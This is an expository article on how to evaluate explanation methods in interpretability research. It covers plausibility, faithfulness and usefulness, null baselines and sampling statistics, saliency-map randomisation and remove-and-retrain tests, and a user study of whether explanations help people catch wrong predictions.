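# What evidence shows that an explanation method works, and how to justify testing it on a subset of the data

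## What an explanation method can claim, and what would count as evidence

Interpretability research, also called explainable AI, studies why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Much of it consists of explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and usually an input, and return an account of why the model behaves as it does. One method highlights the words in a text that influenced a classifier. Another describes in a sentence what a single unit in a network responds to, and another identifies a small part of the network as responsible for a particular skill. These explanations are harder to test than the models themselves. Anyone can check a classifier's label against the right answer, but there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare against, because writing one would require the knowledge of the model's reasoning that the explanation was meant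 to provide.

Suppose a research team trains a classifier to label film reviews positive or negative, and builds a method that highlights the words behind each label. Their paper prints ten reviews. The method highlights "dreadful" in one and "a joy from start to finish" in another, and the team concludes that it explains the classifier convincingly. Many real papers resemble this invented one.

"Convincingly" could mean that people who see the highlights believe them, which would make the explanations plausible. It could mean that the highlighted words are the ones the classifier relied on, which would make the explanations faithful to what the model computes. Or it could mean that people or programs do some stated job better with the highlights than without them, which would make the explanations useful. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, and so does any further claim that the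 method beats a rival or works on the thousands of reviews the paper doesn't print.

| Claim | Minimum experiment | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Outsiders rate the explanations alongside decoys, without knowing which is which | The decoys score as high |
| Faithful | Change the parts of the input or model that the explanation names, and change random parts for comparison | The named parts affect the output no more than random ones |
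| Useful | People or programs do the task with and without the explanations | They do no better with them |
| Better than a rival | Run both methods on the same items with the same score | The rival does as well or better |
| Holds beyond the items shown | Draw new items at random from everything the claim is about | The score drops to what the method gets when there is nothing to find |

The last column applies only if the study is large enough to detect a difference that matters. If twelve people label reviews no better with the highlights than without them, that result doesn't support the claim that the highlights are useful, but it doesn't refute it either.

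### Plausible, faithful and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately and name the one they are testing. One of their examples is a system trained on human-written reasons to give a reason for each of a model's decisions. It learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in that training ties its output to the model's computation. Confusing the two properties can do harm, as in their hypothetical example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no cause to doubt it.

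Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with words that human annotators marked as important, since annotators mark what a model ought to use. Suppose the film classifier has learned to rely on scores such as "3/10" that reviewers type at the end. A faithful explanation would highlight the score, but it would look worse to a reader than an unfaithful one, which might highlight "dreadful".

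In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe four cases for heat maps, which colour the regions of an image that supposedly determined the model's output. A sensible-looking map can come from a sound model and a sound explanation method, or from a flawed model and a flawed method. An odd-looking map may come from a sound method applied to a flawed model, or from a flawed method applied to a sound model. A viewer who judges a map by its appearance reaches the right conclusion only when model and method are both sound.

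Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. That might be good enough for someone who only wants to know when to rely on an answer. An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, give the example of an explanation that states exactly which change would reverse a decision, but the change is to the person's age or race, so the explanation doesn't help anyone seeking a different outcome.

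Testing faithfulness therefore requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal part of a model, made to see what changes in the output. When an explanation highlights words, the usual intervention is erasure. Researchers delete the highlighted words to see whether the label changes, then keep only those words to see whether it stays the same. For claims about a model's interior, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence by strength, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Predicting refusals from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that a network produces at one layer while processing an input, supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer. Changing the activations and seeing refusals change supports the stronger claim that intervening there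 affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new kind of prompt.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a toy model to show a weakness of erasure. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Deleting A doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal, so A looks irrelevant. But keeping only A also preserves the output, so A looks like the whole explanation. Three different explanations (A alone, B alone, or both) reproduce the output perfectly. Moshkovitz and colleagues note a related problem in practice, where a heat-map method can pass some of the proposed tests of faithfulness and fail others, so an author who claims faithfulness should say which test the method passed.

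Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must go wrong on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. A graded claim is harder to refute with a single counterexample, but whoever makes it must report a number and say which inputs it covers.

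### Three levels of evaluation

The table does not specify who or what does the testing. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of testing, which most later reviews have kept.

In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, experts do the real task. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors diagnose patients with it, and an important comparison is how well they do with explanations that other people wrote. Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give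 a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score that stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the claim should match the evaluation. To claim that a method helps doctors, researchers should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to diagnosis. Counting rules is enough to support a claim that a method produces shorter rule lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automatic scores most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people need. They also allow such scores when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

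Others are less willing to treat human studies as the better evidence. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, report the objections that user studies favour simple explanations that fit what people already expect, that their results are hard to replicate, and that a study run too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Separating the level of an evaluation from the claim it tests resolves part of this disagreement. Asking people which explanation they prefer measures plausibility, while forward simulation, also done by people, gives evidence about whether the explanation carries information about the model's behaviour. Automatic scores also test different claims. Deleting highlighted words tests faithfulness, but counting how many highlights agree with human annotations tests only plausibility, even when a program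 does the counting.

### Which items, and compared with what

Three more terms describe the design of any of these experiments. The target population is all the inputs, models or model parts that a claim is about. For the film-review paper, it might be every review in a test set of 25,000, or every review the classifier will ever meet, and the paper should state which. The evaluation subset is the part of the population that was tested, here ten reviews. The selection rule is the procedure used to choose that subset, such as "we drew ten at random" or "we took the ten that looked best".

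Even a good average over the target population can hide uneven quality. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use "homogeneity" to describe whether a property such as faithfulness holds equally across inputs, especially across subgroups. A method could be faithful on short reviews and very unfaithful on long ones, and a subset with few long reviews would not reveal the difference.

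The fourth term, the null baseline, is the same analysis run where the claimed structure is absent or randomised, to show what score arises without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got "significant" brain activity out of the standard analysis. The salmon served as a null baseline because it had no brain activity, so the result showed that the analysis could report activity where there was none.

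The same work carries out such a test on film reviews, using the widely studied language model BERT. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Using 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT to predict whether a passage was positive or negative. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, which many papers would have reported as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights. No layer of the real model did statistically significantly better than the random copies, although the later layers were trending upward.

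To compute the p-value, we count the random copies that score at least as high as the real model, add one, and divide by the number of copies plus one. The p-value is the standard measure of how surprising a score would be if training had contributed nothing. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few copies can produce a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

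In a second experiment, which used probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only BERT's middle layers beat the copies with randomised weights. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in each word's input representation, and random layers preserve it. Guessing and randomised weights are both legitimate baselines. Beating guessing shows that the information is there, while beating randomised weights shows that the trained network added some of it.

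### What ten examples can establish

Suppose the film-review team improve their design. They draw ten reviews at random, apply an erasure test, and find that the explanation passes on eight. How much can they infer from that about all 25,000 reviews?

The standard error measures how far the observed share of successes would typically vary from one random sample to another. It is √(s(1 − s)/n), where *s* is the observed share and *n* is the number of items. For eight successes out of ten, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.126. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 55% to 105%. A method can't succeed on more than 100% of reviews, so the formula doesn't work at this sample size. It does even worse with ten successes out of ten, where the standard error is zero and the interval shows no uncertainty.

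The Wilson interval avoids both faults. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For eight successes out of ten, the centre is 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The method might pass on anywhere from half of the reviews to nearly all of them. Eighty successes out of a hundred would narrow the interval to 71% to 87%. Even with ten successes out of ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%.

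All of this assumes random selection. Suppose the method produces a good explanation for one review in five. If ten reviews were drawn at random, all ten explanations would be good about once in ten million draws. But a researcher who looks through a hundred reviews will find at least ten good explanations more than 99% of the time, and can report only those ten. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten starts at 72%, far above the true rate of 20%.

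The size of the distortion depends on the selection rule. Let *t* be the true share of good explanations, *a* the chance that the author prints a good one, and *b* the chance that the author prints a bad one. The share of good explanations in print then tends towards ta/(ta + (1 − t)b). If the author has no preference, *a* equals *b* and the printed share tends towards *t*. If the author never prints a bad one, the printed share is 1 whatever *t* is. If the author is four times as likely to print a good explanation as a bad one, a true share of 50% becomes 80% in print. Readers do not know *a* and *b*, and often the author does not either, so readers cannot correct the printed share. Printing more examples chosen the same way narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the bias.

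One hand-picked example is enough to show that something can happen, and a handful may suggest what to test next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts this kind of exploratory work from its statistical requirements. But such examples are weak evidence of how often a method works.

### How common weak evidence is

Nauta and colleagues give the fullest picture of the years before large language models dominated the field. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and kept the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked right, while 58% included some form of quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with users. Of the papers with user studies, 23% recruited experts in the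 relevant domain, or about one in twenty of all the papers. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period. But quantitative evaluations did not always measure something relevant. In 73 of the papers, they measured just one property of the explanations, often agreement with what people already believed, which is again a measure of plausibility.

A position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML includes a survey of more recent work and a checklist for authors. They filtered abstracts by keyword from six conferences (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, ICLR in 2024 and 2025), then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified 617 papers as mainly about explainability. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Averaged over the six conferences, 77% of papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test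 faithfulness, 11% claimed a user study, and 11% claimed to define formally what they meant by interpretability or explainability.

These figures are based on what authors claim, as Moshkovitz and colleagues stress. A paper with one weak erasure test counts towards the 56% just as a thorough one does, so the share with good evidence of faithfulness is presumably lower. To check the language model, they answered 25 randomly chosen pairs of paper and question by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%, with a Wilson interval of 70% to 96%). The 88% is also an average over 20 different questions, with barely one check for each, and errors matter most on questions where the answer is usually no. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, those errors would make up about two-fifths of the 11%.

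The drop from 22% of papers with user studies to 11% could mostly reflect which conferences were surveyed, rather than a loss of interest in users. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their procedure on two of those conferences for 2025, they found user studies in 19% of the explainability papers at CVPR and 20% at ACL.

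Joshi and colleagues took 50 papers on the internals of models and compared the strength of each claim with the strength of the method behind it. For example, "the model encodes X" counted as too strong when the only evidence was that a probe could predict X. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than their evidence, or 47% if merely conventional phrases are excused. However, a language model did the main annotation, seven models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately, and a hedged "may encode" counted the same as a flat "encodes". The team also did not choose the papers at random, and they warn against taking the result as a sign that the findings themselves are wrong.

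Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who use these methods, most of them academics, and analysed 34 responses. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations helpful may have been more likely to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

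## Saliency maps: what happens when the network's weights are randomised

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel in an image by its importance to a classifier's output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "junco", a small bird, and the brightest pixels on the map cover the bird. The map looks plausible, but its appearance does not establish that the network based its answer on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports that this kind of visual appeal often guided the people who proposed new saliency methods, and tests whether the maps depend on the network at all.

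The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score, meaning the rate at which the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate it with a "network" that has two inputs and two weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −0.5, a small rise in x₁ raises the output by three times as much, and a small rise in x₂ lowers it by half the size of that rise. The gradient is (3, −0.5), so the map consists of the weights themselves, and randomising the weights would randomise the map. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the input, and backpropagation computes it by working back through the layers from the class score to the pixels.

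Gradient maps of real photographs look noisy, and researchers have proposed many cleaner-looking variants. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. One variant, guided backpropagation, changes how gradients pass back through the network's ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient that reaches a ReLU. The resulting maps are crisp and show recognisable objects.

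### Why a picture is not enough

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with the output of an edge detector. An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, with no trained network involved. The maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. A bird's outline, eye and feathers all contain edges, so a filter with no training on birds will highlight the bird too.

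They also worked out how a network can produce edges without having learned anything. In a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the gradient does too, even if the filter's weights are random.

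Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and then to the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so nobody could use such a map to learn how the trained network estimates age.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

The main test, cascading randomisation, destroys what the network has learned one layer at a time:

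1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no learned weights remain. Inception v3 takes 17 stages.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A second version randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact. This shows which layers a map depends on. In both versions, the randomised network is a null baseline. Researchers also use this control for features learned from a language model's activations.

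Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. They calculated Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and a fourth measure compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared maps of 50 photographs against random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero. They report no other image count, so readers cannot tell how many images the main results are based on.

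The tests used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, and two smaller networks, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

| Method | How it scores pixels | After weight randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the class score | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the coarse feature maps in the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient | Map changes |
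| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between them | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

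The two mixed results depend on how one measures similarity. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included, but stayed high with absolute values. The linear example shows why. Gradient × input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), so if x₂ is a black pixel with value zero, its score is zero for any weights. The black background of a digit therefore still scores zero after randomisation, which keeps the digit's outline visible.

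The label test keeps the architecture but changes what the network learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps for this network differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still covered most of the digit. If someone retrained a network on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses and a map stayed the same, that map could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

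### The verdict depends on the images

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offered another reason why the maps might match. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. A saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but the digit is also the only thing a random network can respond to. Even a perfect explanation method might therefore give similar maps for both networks. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, could have the same problem.

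In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both which images the researchers test and what the trained network learns. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare the trained and random networks separately for each task, then average over the tasks that the image could have come from:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test covers only natural tasks such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the correct map should differ from the random network's map:

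- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to say which ones were incomplete.
- **Digits with added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Paired photographs.** They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group of five that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy.

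Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks on all of these tasks. In the paired photographs, for example, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but highlighted both pictures when it was random.

This evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores over a test set. The examples are stronger evidence than usual because Yona and Greenfeld built the tasks and so knew which object determined the label. They concede that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same maps for trained and random networks on the ordinary digit task, and that nobody should debug a network with a method whose maps don't depend on it. But they argue that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to choose between them.

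The two sets of results are compatible. A single task on which guided backpropagation responds to training is enough to refute the claim that its maps never depend on what a network has learned. But the method still fails the original test on ordinary digit classifiers, so the newer result doesn't help someone who is debugging one. Because the outcome can depend on the test images, an author who reports a pass or a failure should say whether the images contained anything the trained network ought to ignore.

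The result of the randomisation test also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four saliency methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and gave each method a score out of 7 for how its maps changed under randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on one detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so on that network the method reduces to the plain gradient. The scores came from visual inspection of 15 randomly drawn images.

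### A bigger change is not a better map

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the method whose maps change most is not necessarily the best. SSIM depends on how two patches vary together, which unrelated patches of noise don't, so a method that outputs fresh random noise for every network gets almost the best possible score. Adding noise to a good method's maps would also improve its score.

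A faithful map should not change completely either. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the early layers keep their learned weights until the end. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either, and an accurate map will leave the lake dark before and after the later layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer and preserve part of the output when that layer becomes random.

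Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an erasure test, using three networks and the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did substantially better on the erasure test than the plain gradient, which passes the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether randomisation affects a map, and advise against using it to rank the methods that pass.

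*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a method called SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of a network. The new map's rank correlation with the original was about 1.00. The intact early layers could account for some similarity, but they don't excuse this failure. The order of the pixels barely changed, so the map hardly depends on what the last three layers learned.

### Removing pixels and retraining

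An erasure test comes closer to faithfulness than a randomisation test does, because it checks whether the highlighted pixels matter. But an image with grey holes in it looks like nothing the network saw in training, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way round this, which they named remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

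1. Train a network, and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
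5. Do the same with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by an edge filter.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images still reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images looking unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

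Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative features had been removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then tested 18 saliency methods on ImageNet, on photographs of food and on photographs of birds. This is the accuracy (%) of the retrained networks after the removal of 90% of pixels, where lower is better for the method:

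| Pixels chosen by | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, which passed the weight test, did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three datasets. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than random choice when only 10% of pixels were removed, and worse when 30% or more were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, shown here in their gradient-based forms, did far better. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute a map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

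One objection is that the retrained network differs from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. However, a drop in accuracy shows only that the pixels carried information about the label, and the original network may have relied on something else.

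*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example. Each input consists of two random bits, and the label equals the first. A map that marks the first bit whatever the network does gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that bit removes all information about the label. If a network relies on the second bit, a map that correctly shows this gets a bad score.

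They then looked for the same problem in real images. Blurring a finished saliency map cannot add information about the network, because the blurring program takes only the map as input, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. On photographs of birds, they removed half of each image without using any network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle, presumably because neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered gaps but not for a large hole.

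Some of the large advantage that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have in the table may come from the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle of the same size would be a fairer null baseline for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad than random pixels.

### Faithfulness scores disagree

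ROAR is one of many scores said to measure faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found such scores too inconsistent to rank methods reliably. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compared several of them on a subset of the ImageNet validation set. The deletion score removes pixels from the most to the least important, and a method does better if the class score falls quickly. The insertion score adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a method does better if the class score rises quickly. Integrated gradients ranked first of eight methods on deletion but seventh on insertion.

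Across images, insertion and deletion scores had correlations between −0.64 and −0.72 for every method, and Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the two scores reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. Part of the correlation may simply arise because both curves include the network's score for the intact image. An image that the network classifies confidently therefore tends to do well on insertion and badly on deletion, whatever the map.

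Ranking the eight methods by their average scores avoids this problem. The insertion and deletion rankings still disagree, with a correlation of −0.62. But the insertion ranking now closely matches the ranking from ROAD, a variant of deletion that replaces the removed pixels with a noisy blend of nearby ones. The correlation between insertion and ROAD is 0.90 across methods, but between −0.67 and −0.90 across images. Eight methods are too few for a precise figure, but because the sign changes, authors should say whether they are correlating across images or methods.

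More recent work finds a similar lack of agreement. *DocXEval* (2026) compares scores on networks that process documents. One faithfulness score correlated moderately with most of the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two scores correlated with none. Those two also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably, so they may be poor measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight versions of faithfulness and argues that the concept itself leaves important choices open, in which case two sound scores could still disagree.

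*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds two more factors, the size of the removed patches and whether the score follows the predicted class or the true one. A method may also do well by exploiting a score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map built by Poppi and colleagues, can beat leading methods on existing measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several scores and reporting where they disagree.

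### How many images, and what a pass supports

The size of the evaluation subset often depends on how much computing the test needs. Hooker and colleagues used full datasets, including all 50,000 ImageNet test images, and trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applies ROAR to eight methods, which took 120 rounds of training. This would have required too much computing on ImageNet, so the paper uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses 1,000 images for its faithfulness scores but only 100 for its randomisation and robustness tests, citing the computing they require. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) runs its randomisation test on 32 randomly drawn pet photographs per run.

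Whether 32 images are enough depends on the claim. Suppose the similarity between the original and randomised maps varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 32 random images then has a margin of error of about ±0.07. That is small enough to distinguish a map that hardly changes, with a similarity near 1, from one that changes completely, with a similarity near 0, but too large to separate two methods with similarities of 0.30 and 0.35. Small samples are also of little use for comparing classes, since even 1,000 images allow only one for each ImageNet class.

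Limited compute is a legitimate reason to test fewer images, provided they are drawn at random from the images the claim covers. Switching to a different dataset is harder to justify, because the claim must then be about that dataset instead. A ROAR result on CIFAR-10 applies to tiny images in ten classes, and testing more of them would not make it evidence about ImageNet.

Passing the weight test is evidence only that, on images like those tested, a method's maps for this network depend on the weights that the researchers randomised. Passing the label test is likewise evidence only that the maps depend on what the network learned from its labels. Neither result shows that the network relied on the highlighted pixels. Random noise can pass the weight test, and the plain gradient passes both tests but does worse under ROAR than pixels chosen at random. Passing also does not show that one method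 is better than another. Showing that people make better decisions with the maps requires a user study.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with randomised copies, which suggests a stronger way to use random networks in testing saliency maps. The test would compare how well each network's map predicts the actual effects of changing the input. Even if the trained network scores clearly better than the random ones, the result holds only for the kinds of change and image tested.

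## User studies: whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions

A saliency map may depend on the network's weights and mark pixels that affect the output, yet still not help someone decide whether the network is right. Papers often claim that explanations let users catch a model's mistakes or know when to trust it, but few include the experiment with people needed to test this. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) presents such an experiment for image classifiers and applies it to four explanation methods.

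### Two tasks and four methods

In HIVE's agreement task, a participant sees a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, then rates the prediction on a four-point scale from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct". In the distinction task, the participant sees four explanations for the same photograph, each for a different class, and picks the one for the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names because participants who recognised what was in the photograph could otherwise answer without looking at the explanations.

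Kim and colleagues tested four explanation methods on photographs of 200 bird species. Two of the methods produce heat maps, which they also tested on ImageNet. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network, while BagNet is a classifier that adds up scores for small patches of the image, so its heat map shows the evidence it used. The other two methods are classifiers that compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are small patches from training images. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them to choose a path down a decision tree. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

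| Method and images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class chosen, model correct | Right class chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
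| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every explanation method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. When shown Grad-CAM explanations of bird classifications, they correctly judged 52.6% of all predictions, both right and wrong, which is slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The explanations barely helped participants find errors, but participants' ratings alone would have suggested that the explanations worked. With Grad-CAM maps, their average confidence in the bird predictions was 2.9 out of 4 when the prediction was correct and 2.8 when it was wrong, both on the trusting side of the scale. Participants also rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating after they learned their scores. When Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate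 a model without explanations would have to be for them to switch to it, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

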